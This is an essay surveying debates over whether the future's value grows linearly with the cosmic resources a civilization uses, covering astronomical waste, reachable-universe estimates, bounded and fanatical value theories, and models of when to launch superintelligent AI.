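# Is the future's value roughly linear in the cosmic resources a civilization uses?

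## The astronomical waste argument, the reachable resources and the cost of delay

On the linear view of value, the most value a civilization could achieve grows, at large scales, in proportion to the resources available to it. For example, a civilization that used a billion times more resources, and used them well, would achieve a billion times more value. The view comes up mainly in the ethics of the long-term future, where the resources are stars and galaxies. It implies that a civilization that never leaves Earth achieves almost none of the value it could have, however well life there goes. Philosophers who hold a bounded view, on which value cannot exceed some fixed ceiling, can avoid that conclusion.

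The literature tends to conflate three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is how much matter and energy a civilization could reach, which physics and engineering settle. The second is how much value those resources could support, which depends partly on technology, but also on what makes lives good and on whether total value is the sum of the value of separate lives. The third is what people ought to do about it, which depends on whether present choices make a difference and on what other duties people have. Most of the famous numbers are estimates of how much a civilization could reach. They cannot show that value is linear in resources, because the universe is just as large if value is bounded.

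### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the question prominent in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Stars are already giving off energy that an advanced civilization could have used to sustain worthwhile lives, and Bostrom estimated the rate of this loss.

Bostrom counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes the Milky Way, and put about 10¹³ stars in it. He borrowed an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so a computer powered by one star could run about 10²⁵ human minds, and computers across the whole supercluster could run 10³⁸. If a lifetime lasts a century, each century of delay forgoes about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ lives per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, he repeated the calculation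 with ten billion biological humans around each star and still got more than 10¹³ lives forgone per second.

So far the argument only calculates capacity. Bostrom moves to value by treating the loss of lives as a correspondingly large loss of value. He assumes that the lives would be worth living, which seems modest for a civilization able to settle a supercluster. He also requires the evaluation of outcomes to be aggregative, so that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other happy people exist. His second condition is that benefits are not discounted for coming later. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, accept both conditions. Someone who values friendship, noble character or art could also accept them, provided that each further instance counts as much as the last. Together the conditions come close to stating the linear view, and Bostrom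 works out their consequences without arguing for them.

He does say that both can be relaxed. Suppose one component of the good is diversity, and extra people add less and less of it as the population grows. The conclusion still holds as long as some other significant component keeps adding up, because at a large enough scale that component outgrows the rest. His claim that "some degree" of time-discounting is also harmless holds only if the discounting is extremely slight or weakens over time. At a constant 1% a year, a benefit ten thousand years away keeps only about 10⁻⁴⁴ of its present weight, which is too little for even a population of 10³⁸ to offset.

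Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" comes down in practice to "Minimize existential risk!", the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. He put reducing this risk ahead of speeding up colonization, even though colonizing one second earlier would add 10²⁹ lives, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone alive could influence last for years or decades. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

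### How much is within reach

Bostrom limited his estimate to the Virgo Supercluster partly because another civilization is more likely to have already claimed some of the resources in a larger region. Later authors tried to estimate the whole cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use.

Cosmic expansion limits the resources a civilization can reach. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates this limit in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The space between groups of galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate, so light leaving Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, under 5% of those in the observable universe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. In about 150 billion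 years, expansion will have moved everything out of reach except the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity binds to the Milky Way. These limits assume the standard cosmological model, in which the density of dark energy stays constant. If dark energy behaves very differently, the boundary could move a long way or disappear.

Nothing with mass travels at the speed of light. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a civilization whose ships average 10% of light speed can reach only a thousandth of the affectable universe. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates that self-replicating probes could reach 116 million galaxies after a single launch at 50% of light speed, 762 million at 80%, and 4.13 billion at 99%. The count at 50% is low because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe. According to *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018), stopping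 to refuel every billion years extends the range of a half-light-speed probe by 86%, which multiplies the volume it can reach about sixfold.

The six hours in the title are the time needed to collect the launch energy. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine machines dismantling Mercury over 31 years and using the material to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. A third of the Sun's output could then power the launch of probes to every reachable galaxy within about six hours, even in their most energy-intensive scenario. This assumes a 30-gram replicator. With a 500-tonne replicator, their upper limit, the same launch would take about 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale. They name intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design. If large dust grains were ten times more common than they assume, travel beyond the Local Group would become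 problematic.

Bostrom's later estimate, in *Superintelligence* (2014), covers the whole endowment and all future time. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) summarises it as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, enough for about 10³⁵ biological lives or at least 10⁵⁸ digital ones. The biological figure assumes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion guide to the book, the digital figure is based on about 10⁸⁵ computer operations, which is 10²⁷ per life.

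These totals are much less certain than the counts of galaxies. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an encyclopedia entry, uses a similar number of stars (4 × 10²⁰) to estimate 10⁵⁴ years of good human life. That is about 10⁵² lifetimes of a century each, a million times fewer than Bostrom's figure. The totals depend on entropy, engineering and the computing needs of a mind, and nobody knows any of these well. The amount of usable matter is also uncertain. Ord notes that 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin plasma between the galaxies, and a civilization might find no way to use either.

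All of these estimates also assume that no other civilizations exist. If others are expanding, humanity can use resources only up to where the frontiers meet. The lack of any visible sign of other civilizations is some evidence that there are none, because many could have reached us by now. Armstrong and Sandberg count over 2.5 million galaxies close enough for probes launched two billion years ago, at half the speed of light, to have already arrived. But they add that a civilization could fairly easily expand unnoticed if it wanted to, and whether the most distant regions are occupied remains unknown.

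A civilization cannot use the whole endowment for a single project. A ship that travels more than half the radius of the affectable universe can never return or get a signal home, and after 150 billion years each group of galaxies will be isolated from the others. A billion times more resources would therefore mostly mean a great many separate societies that never hear from one another again. This is consistent with linear value if the welfare of strangers adds up regardless of contact, but if value lies in a shared culture or a common achievement, there is less reason to think that the billionth isolated galaxy adds as much as the first.

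### What a year of delay costs

Ord estimates that cosmic expansion puts about three galaxies out of reach for every year of waiting, while other estimates are slightly more than one. The estimates rely on the same physics but count different galaxies. The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light-year per year, and the number of galaxies in the lost shell depends on how densely they fill space. Ord uses a survey-based density that includes faint galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies, which are less than half as numerous per unit of volume, so their density gives the lower figure.

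The proportion of galaxies lost to delay matters more for decisions than the number, and it hardly depends on how densely galaxies are spread. A sphere 16.5 billion light-years in radius loses about 1 part in 5 billion of its volume when it shrinks by one light-year. A delay of a million years loses 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, ten million years loses 0.2%, and a billion years loses about 20%.

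If value is linear, losing 1% of the resources means losing 1% of the value. A delay that loses 1% of the resources then does as much harm as one extra percentage point of existential risk, assuming that survival is otherwise nearly certain. That delay is about 50 million years on Ord's figures, compared with Bostrom's "over 10 million". If the chance of survival is one half, the equivalent delay doubles, because half the time the civilization would not have survived to use the lost resources.

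The two answers differ because Bostrom and Ord count different losses. Bostrom gives no derivation, but his figure fits a civilization that can use its resources for a billion years or more. Each year of delay then forfeits a billionth of that use, so a delay of 10 million years forfeits 1%. Ord counts only the galaxies that move out of reach during the delay. His model has no loss within the galaxies that the civilization still reaches, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light and nearly all of their potential energy remains when the settlers arrive. If starlight were the only usable energy, the arrival date would also matter, but the loss would rise only to about 1 part in 4 billion a year.

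On either model, a linear valuer should trade speed for safety at almost any realistic rate of exchange. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste* estimates that ten years of delay might lose a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade would reduce that value by a thousandth in expectation, a million times more. The page also notes that writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay. The distinction matters because the loss from delay is negligible next to the loss from extinction, which is nearly all attainable value.

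Sandberg calculates that over a journey of a billion light-years, waiting a year to launch is worthwhile if it increases travel speed by roughly a billionth. Competition undermines this reason to wait, because the first group to reach a galaxy may keep it, and a group with fewer resources has reason to launch early and in secret. How much is lost by waiting therefore depends partly on who else would get the resources and what they would do with them.

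The same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence, because Bostrom and colleagues expect the technology for settling space to mature within some years of strongly superintelligent AI. On Ord's figure, postponing such AI by a decade would lose 2 parts in a billion of the endowment. For someone who cares only about total value and accepts the linear view, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by as little as 1 in 500 million. A pause could fail to meet even this low threshold if it hands the lead to a more careless developer or prolongs a dangerous period. Whether a given slowdown lowers the risk is an empirical question that the size of the endowment doesn't settle. People who give special weight to those alive today face a different trade-off, since those people may die as a result of the delay.

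### Effective accelerationism and the Kardashev scale

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) also think on a cosmic scale, and they favour speed. Their movement formed online in 2022 around two pseudonymous founders. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) offered a "physics-first view" of its principles. The *Notes* start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter out of equilibrium reorganises itself to extract energy from its surroundings, and that life emerged from this process. Effective accelerationists see intelligence and economic growth as continuations of the same process, and they want technology to speed it up.

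They often describe the goal as climbing the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised to classify civilizations by the power they command. The original scale had three levels, and Ord adds one at the bottom, for the earliest civilization, and one at the top.

| Level | What the civilization commands | Power in watts |
|---|---|---|
| K0 | Ancient Mesopotamia at the dawn of writing | about 10⁸ |
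| K1 | The sunlight that falls on a planet | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| K2 | The output of a star | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| K3 | The output of a galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| K4 | The affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ |

Humanity today commands about 12 trillion watts, which puts it a little over halfway from K0 to K1.

If value were proportional to power, each step up the Kardashev scale would multiply value at least a billionfold. Even then, a linear valuer who wants civilization to reach K4 should care far more about whether it gets there than about when, for the reasons Bostrom gave. The case for acceleration therefore needs a further premise, such as that stagnation is the greater danger. That premise may be true, but it is a claim about risk and does not follow from thermodynamics.

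The inference from power to value is itself weak. Dissipative adaptation is a hypothesis about what matter tends to do, and matter could tend strongly toward results that aren't good. Jezos and bayeslord connect the two by predicting that unconscious, "zombie" forms of higher intelligence will lose out to conscious ones because they are at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. If they are right, energy would at least flow to beings with experiences, but those experiences might not be good. The prediction is also speculative, given how little anyone knows about which physical systems are conscious.

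A civilization can also use or control vast resources without creating a proportionate amount of value. In Sandberg's idealised race for the universe, a group seeking the highest speeds turns about 27% of its available mass into probes and burns the other 73% to launch them. Burning that mass improves nobody's life except through whatever the probes later build. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a civilization that posts "police probes" across the cosmos only to stop anyone else from using it. That civilization would control billions of galaxies containing almost nothing of value.

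Ord's discussion of computation gives the opposite case. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years, the same energy could in principle power a trillion times more computation than it can now, although other physicists dispute whether waiting would help, and real hardware may never work at such temperatures. A civilization that wanted to get the most thought from its resources would store them for an immense time and then compute extremely slowly to keep its machines cold. It would rank near the bottom of the Kardashev scale while it did most of its thinking.

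## Linear, bounded and satisficing views of value

Bostrom worked out what follows if value keeps adding up, but he did not defend that assumption. The most systematic recent defence of something close to it is *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, part of the Better Futures series from the research group Forethought. They conclude that, on most plausible moral views, a civilization that survived and grew rich without anyone deliberately aiming at the best outcome would fall far short of it. Their argument depends largely on how value grows with resources.

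### Measuring value with gambles

To call one future twice as good as another, you need a scale, and Forethought defines one using gambles. Extinction has value 0, and the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has value 1. Any other future has value p if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction. For example, a future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin toss between the two.

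The method works for any moral view that compares every pair of prospects and satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Forethought sets aside views on which some futures are incomparable.

The main test case is "common-sense utopia", a free and happy society of a hundred billion people, treated here as confined to our solar system. Most people would probably refuse to swap it for a gamble with a 60% chance of a better future and a 40% chance of extinction. If they are right that the gamble is worse, common-sense utopia is worth more than 60% as much as the better future, counting extinction as zero.

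Under this definition, the scale reflects attitudes to risk as well as the amount of good in an outcome. Suppose someone believes that two happy planets contain twice as much good as one, but thinks it worse to gamble with a civilization than to keep what it has. On Forethought's scale that person does not hold a linear view, even though they add up goods just as Bostrom does. People may therefore disagree about whether value is linear only because they disagree about risk.

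### What linear views require

According to Forethought, linear views tie value to resources because they treat value as separable, meaning that each large region of the universe contributes an amount that does not depend on what the other regions contain. The universe looks much the same everywhere at that scale, so twice as many regions can hold twice as much value.

With 20 billion reachable galaxies, an ideal society that fills only the Milky Way scores 5 × 10⁻¹¹, assuming nobody else would put the other galaxies to very good use. Common-sense utopia occupies one of roughly 10²² star systems, so it scores about 10⁻²² even if it uses its star perfectly.

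A civilization also has to use the resources well. If each parcel of resources contributes value independently, some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. Forethought expects most other arrangements to yield far less, citing as evidence a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence for a claim about every possible mind, but if the claim is true, a civilization could fill the universe with happy people and still miss most of the attainable value. Forethought calls a view "fussy" if few futures come close to the best on it, and "easygoing" if many do. Linear views are fussy about both the amount of resources and their use.

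### Fanaticism

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is worth 200,000 times more than a guaranteed ideal Milky Way. If the best feasible future has a value of 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 10⁻⁵ and the guarantee 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Even if slow ships limited the best feasible future to a thousandth of the reachable galaxies, the gamble would still be worth 200 times more. To many people, this seems to refute the linear view. Philosophers call it fanaticism to rank a tiny chance of enormous value above a guarantee of something very good.

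Avoiding fanaticism also has unwelcome implications. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a trade that multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance that the ticket works by 0.1%. That looks like an excellent deal, and so does each further trade on the same terms. After 50,000 trades, the chance is below one in 10²¹, and the person almost certainly dies that night. Anyone who thinks this is a bad result must either refuse some trade, however many years it adds, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call it timid to refuse and reckless to accept every trade. For someone who ranks options by expected value, being timid means holding that value has an upper limit.

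Timidity has strange results even when no probability is tiny. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring a person very close to the upper limit of value, and they are offered a coin toss that gives them 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second toss gives them 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, but the misery on tails lasts one second longer. Timidity implies that they should prefer the first toss, because the extra years are worth almost nothing to them and the extra second of misery still counts.

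Recklessness leads to an obsession with infinity, because if a large enough finite prize justifies any gamble, so does an infinite prize at any probability above zero. Beckstead and Thomas describe a civilization that spends nearly everything on research into infinite value, which it is almost sure is impossible, when it could have built a finite utopia. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* applies the same objection to choices today. Nobody can be completely certain that infinite value is unattainable, and it would be suspiciously convenient if the tiny chances of it attached to different acts always cancelled out.

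Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues for the fanatical conclusion without assuming that people should maximise expected value. His best-known argument is that if you reject fanaticism, the ranking of two present-day options can depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, even though neither option affects it, a result most people find absurd.

The philosopher Jeffrey Russell showed that two assumptions in one version of this argument conflict if fanaticism is true. One is that adding the same background gamble to two options never changes their ranking. The other is stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose a gamble has a ½ chance of paying 2, a ¼ chance of paying 4, and so on without end. Playing it only if a coin lands heads is as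 good as playing it only if the coin lands tails. If we add the heads version to both options, the first pays double on heads and nothing on tails, while the second pays the normal amount whichever way the coin lands. The second is now better by stochastic dominance, so adding the same gamble to both options has changed their ranking.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson replies by restricting the first assumption to backgrounds that are statistically independent of the choice, as events in ancient Egypt usually are. He shows that a sufficiently uncertain background then makes the risky option dominate the safe one, which restores the argument for fanaticism. The repaired argument also supports nearly all of expected value theory's rankings, so anyone who thinks moderate risk aversion is reasonable has reason to doubt the argument's premises.

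These results bear less directly on the linear view than they seem to, because they concern prizes of unlimited size and the reachable universe is finite. Someone could reject fanaticism in Wilkinson's sense by setting a ceiling on value at a billion times the value of the best feasible future. Below that ceiling, they could still treat value as almost linear in resources, and they would still prefer the 0.001% gamble.

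Value can also be unbounded without making common-sense utopia nearly worthless by comparison. Suppose value is the logarithm of the number of happy people. It has no ceiling, so a large enough prize justifies any gamble. But if common-sense utopia contains 10¹¹ people and the same society around every reachable star would contain 10³³, common-sense utopia scores 11/33, or one third. Forethought sets aside views like this because they share the fanaticism of linear views without being separable. That is a fair objection to their plausibility, but setting them aside excludes views that score common-sense utopia between 10⁻²² and nearly 1.

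### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

The simplest bounded view sets a ceiling on the total value of everything that exists. Forethought argues that this view is linear in practice. The universe is probably vast and full of other civilizations, so anything humanity adds is tiny relative to the total, and any smooth value curve is nearly straight over a small enough range.

Whether that holds depends on the curve. Let X be the total amount of good in the universe, B the part that exists elsewhere, c the part humanity adds, and k the scale on which the curve bends. If value is X/(X + k), humanity's contribution is

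kc / ((B + k)(B + c + k)).

When B is much larger than c, the denominator hardly changes with c, so the contribution is proportional to c. Forethought is right about this curve. If common-sense utopia scores 0.8 in an otherwise empty universe, its score drops to about 10⁻²² once B is a million times larger than anything humanity could add.

If value is 1 − e^(−X/k), humanity's contribution is

e^(−B/k) × (1 − e^(−c/k)).

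Here B appears only in the first factor, which shrinks every possible contribution by the same proportion. If we rescale value so that the best feasible future is worth 1, B disappears, so a common-sense utopia that scores 0.8 in an empty universe also scores 0.8 in a crowded one. Forethought's argument fails because a step is small only relative to the distance over which the slope changes. On the first curve that distance grows with B, while on the exponential it is always k. Some curves that approach their ceiling even faster than the exponential bend more sharply as B grows.

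The exponential has no floor, and net harm gets worse exponentially. With k set so that common-sense utopia scores 0.8, about thirty star systems' worth of misery in an otherwise empty universe scores below −10²¹. A one-in-10²¹ chance of that outcome would outweigh the difference between extinction and the best feasible future. The exponential also can't rank options by expected value against the very uncertain backgrounds in Wilkinson's repaired argument, because every option's expected value there is minus infinity. It is a counterexample to Forethought's general claim, but few people would want to adopt it given these problems.

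Even on X/(X + k), the claim requires near-certainty that B is huge. If nothing of value exists elsewhere, humanity's choices can change total value by up to 1, compared with less than 10⁻³⁴ in the crowded universe just described. Even if the chance of this is one in a billion, it dominates the expected value, and common-sense utopia returns to 0.8. Beckstead and Thomas describe the same effect in a utopia with a glorious recorded history. Its citizens may have to base their choices on the remote possibility that the historians lied, because their choices matter much only if the world is far enough from the ceiling. Forethought says only that other civilizations are very likely, which is not enough to make this view linear in practice.

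A broader version of Forethought's point has better support. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that many views on which value is not a simple sum agree with one on which it is, given a large enough unaffected background population. Under average utilitarianism, for example, adding one person with welfare u to N people whose average is w changes the average by (u − w)/(N + 1). When N is enormous, each new person contributes roughly the same multiple of u − w, so value is roughly linear in the number of equally happy new people. But adding people makes things worse if they are less happy than the background average.

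### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

Difference-making views count only the value our civilization adds. If that value has a low upper bound, a common-sense utopia can score close to 1 however much value exists elsewhere. Forethought thinks these views offer the most promising way to defend an easygoing position, but objects to each version.

One objection to all of them is that they violate stochastic dominance. Suppose the rest of the universe contains one planet's worth of good if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Plan A adds one planet's worth either way. Plan B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than two on tails. Under A, the universe has even odds of ending up with one or two planets' worth, and under B it has even odds of one or slightly more than two. B is better for the universe, but a difference-making view with diminishing returns can favour A because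 A's contribution is steadier. A defender could answer that people are responsible for their own contribution and not for the total. That is reasonable as a claim about duty, but harder to accept as a claim about which outcome is better.

Bounded views also have to combine goods and bads. Suppose goods and bads count separately, each with its own ceiling, and bads weigh as much as goods. If common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to the ceiling on goods, then one star system's worth of misery gets at least halfway to the ceiling on bads. A civilization spanning 10²² stars reaches that point when one part in 10²² of its resources goes to something bad, a proportion equivalent to about four millionths of a cent out of the world's $400 trillion in wealth. Such a future scores at most 0.5, however good the rest of it is. So although these views make a good future possible with few resources,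 a very large civilization achieves one only if almost none of its resources go to something bad.

Alternatively, the ceiling can apply to the total after bads are subtracted from goods. This version is easygoing, because a large surplus of goods can make up for many bads. Forethought objects that it lets tiny changes make a huge difference to how good the future is. If goods and bads cancel exactly across millions of galaxies, the future is as good as extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make it close to the best.

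This objection seems weaker than Forethought suggests. If the rest of the future sums to zero, adding a utopia to it should be worth as much as adding one to nothing. This kind of separability makes linear views attractive. People who find the jump absurd may be doubting that vast misery can cancel against vast happiness, and that doubt counts equally against linear views that add the two together.

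A more serious problem for this version is that it has no floor. If goods have a ceiling and bads do not, a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a wonderful one, and extinction starts to look attractive. Adding a floor creates a different problem. In a world already near the floor, the view would imply that it is worth tossing a coin between unlimited further misery and enough happiness to offset the existing misery.

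### Satisficing

Someone can accept the linear view and still refuse the 0.001% gamble, because how they rank outcomes doesn't settle how they should choose between them. Forethought itself notes that a linear view is compatible with a rule against fanatical gambles.

Satisficing permits any option that is good enough, even when a better one is available. A satisficer can believe that the best feasible future is 10²² times better than common-sense utopia and still settle for common-sense utopia. But someone who maximises a bounded value function can't settle for a common-sense utopia that scores 0.8 if they could raise the score to 0.9 without sacrificing anything else.

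Under uncertainty, a satisficer has to decide what must be good enough. If it is expected value, satisficing does not prevent fanaticism. On a linear scale, the 0.001% gamble has far more expected value than common-sense utopia, so if the utopia is good enough, the gamble is too. If the satisficer instead looks at the chance of a good enough outcome, the gamble fails badly, because its chance is 0.001%, compared with 100% for the utopia. But someone who always maximises that chance behaves exactly like someone with a two-level bounded value function, and faces the usual objections to timidity.

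### What changes for AI strategy

Forethought compares two abstract options that resemble choices an AI developer or a government might face. The safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table scores both options on three views of value. Common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on the bounded views. Dystopia scores −1 in the first two columns and −10,000 in the third, where value has a ceiling but effectively no floor.

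| Option | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | about 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 |

On the linear view, the 90% chance of common-sense utopia adds almost no value, and the upside-focused option is better even though it quadruples the risk of extinction. If dystopia is worth −1, the safety-focused option is better whenever common-sense utopia is worth more than about 0.61. But even a linear valuer should choose the safety-focused option if they think dystopia is more than 6.5 times as bad as the best future is good.

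Few people are certain which view is right, but averaging the scores across views is hard because each view fixes only the ratios between differences in value. The views don't determine how a unit on one compares with a unit on another. Someone might give 20% credence to the linear view and 80% to the view bounded above and below. If both views assign the same value to the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, the safety-focused option scores higher, 0.63 to 0.60. If they instead agree on the value of common-sense utopia, which Forethought's illustration puts at 0.0001 on the linear scale, every number on the linear scale grows 8,000-fold. The upside-focused option then scores higher for anyone whose credence in the linear view exceeds about one in 26,000.

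Forethought rejects the method that assigns extinction the same value on every moral view, and does likewise for the best feasible future, because it makes a view's weight depend on astronomy. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have cut the linear view's influence on everyday choices by a factor of a billion. Forethought finds two other methods more plausible. One gives each view the same overall spread of values and rates safety about equal to the upside-focused option, but slightly ahead. The other compares pairs of views using judgments they share, such as how bad a given amount of suffering is, and strongly favours the upside-focused option. Forethought also mentions the counterargument that a linear valuer who did not yet know the size of the universe would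 want the most influence in universes far richer than ours, and so should have little say in this one.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any credence in a reckless theory makes a person reckless if they apply expected utility theory to moral uncertainty and always prefer an option that every view they take seriously ranks higher. Under these conditions, the person's overall value scale must be a weighted sum of the scales of those views, and a sum with one unbounded term is unbounded. They regard this as a possible reason to reject that treatment of moral uncertainty. One alternative is to follow the view you find most likely. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines bounded value functions and normalisation as other ways to avoid the result.

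MacAskill (2025) makes the largest practical claim in the series in *Better Futures*. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding near-term catastrophe, including AI takeover, and that the future would then be worth 10% of the best feasible future. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, which at 10% of the best feasible value is an expected gain of 2%. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 90% of that value in 80% of cases, an expected gain of 72%. By this estimate, improving the futures in which humanity survives has 36 times the scale of ensuring survival. The ratio rises to 361 if the chance of survival is 95% and the future is worth 5% of the best, and to 9,801 if those figures are 99% and 1%.

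The 10%, which matters most here, does not depend entirely on the linear view, because Forethought also argues that a future could lose most of its value by failing on one of several dimensions, such as freedom or the treatment of digital minds. In its toy model, value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average future is worth about 3% of the maximum. But someone who thinks surviving futures would typically resemble common-sense utopia, and scores that utopia at 0.8, gets a ratio of exactly 1.

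A high ratio is a reason to do AI work beyond preventing takeover. MacAskill suggests preventing small groups from seizing power, giving AI systems good and reflective values as well as making them correctable, and improving the decisions that will shape the world after advanced AI, including those on space governance and the rights of digital beings. But the ratio compares only the size of the two problems, and improving the long-run future may be much harder than preventing a catastrophe. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

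## Existing people, suffering and the case against expansion

Linear and bounded views disagree about the value of extra resources once a civilization is thriving. Other critics of the linear view ask who would benefit from those resources, or whether expanding into space would be good at all.

### Person-affecting views

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter for how they affect particular people, so creating extra happy people is not in itself a gain. The trillions of unborn people in the utilitarian version of *Astronomical Waste* therefore don't count. Almost any choice that shapes the far future also changes who gets born, so in practice the view mainly counts people alive now. If none of them will live to use the stars, extinction would cut each of their lives short by about 40 years. At the end of the paper, Bostrom puts a loss of that size in the same range as world poverty,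 hunger and disease.

Bostrom's answer changes if technology might keep some of today's people alive long enough to benefit, and he thought it unwarranted to put the chance of that below about 1%. An equal split of 10²² stars would give each of eight billion people more than a trillion. Whether a trillion stars are worth much more to someone than one star depends on how much use one person can make of them. Bostrom notes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But future technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and longer subjective lives, and it isn't clear that the returns would ever fall off sharply. If they don't, value could be linear in resources even on a person-affecting view. Speed would then matter as well as safety, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives would gain nothing.

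Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out this balance using much smaller stakes than galaxies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligent AI held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, they could expect about 1,400 more. Suppose that launching such an AI has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching then gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if

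(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Waiting is usually a better alternative than never launching, because safety research can lower the risk. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying at the current rate. Let m₀ be that death rate (0.025), m₁ the rate after success (about 0.0007) and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes as soon as the risk is no greater than

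(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The table applies this formula to several rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 9 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7 years |
| 50% | 3% | 4 years |

Very slow progress on safety favours an early launch because people die faster than the technology gets safer, and very fast progress also favours one because the danger soon passes.

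Caring less about later years makes waiting more attractive. With a 3% discount rate, the wait in the 5% row grows from 9 years to 15. If life after success is also twice as good as life now, the wait shrinks to 6 years.

All these figures treat a 1,400-year life as worth exactly 35 times a 40-year life, which applies the linear view within one person's life. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom therefore adds mildly diminishing returns to extra years, using a typical value from health economics. This lengthens the waits somewhat, and in the simple model it would lower the 97% threshold to about 93%. Bostrom concedes that the best launch date would be significantly later if returns diminished so strongly that years beyond about seventy added little to a life. He rejects that idea because he thinks much of its appeal comes from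 the frailty and loneliness that now accompany old age.

His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He favours building the system quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years, because researchers can learn most about a system's safety once they have it. He warns that a badly designed pause could shift development to less scrupulous actors or become a permanent ban. Effective anti-ageing treatments that did not depend on superintelligence would justify a much longer wait.

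The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's argument reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations and replaces people's actual preferences with their expected well-being. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

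Another objection restates the gamble as an offer to kill 97% of people for certain and give 1,400 years to each of the other 3%. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the simple model favours accepting. Most people would find the offer monstrous, yet it would leave survivors who could carry humanity on, whereas the original gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, even when the numbers match.

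He has also said that the person-affecting stance is not his all-things-considered view, though it may be part of a more plausible one. Even a modest concern for posterity changes the results. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the wait rises from 9 years to about 22 if people would give up a tenth of their maximum life expectancy for future generations, and the risk at launch falls from 32% to 16%.

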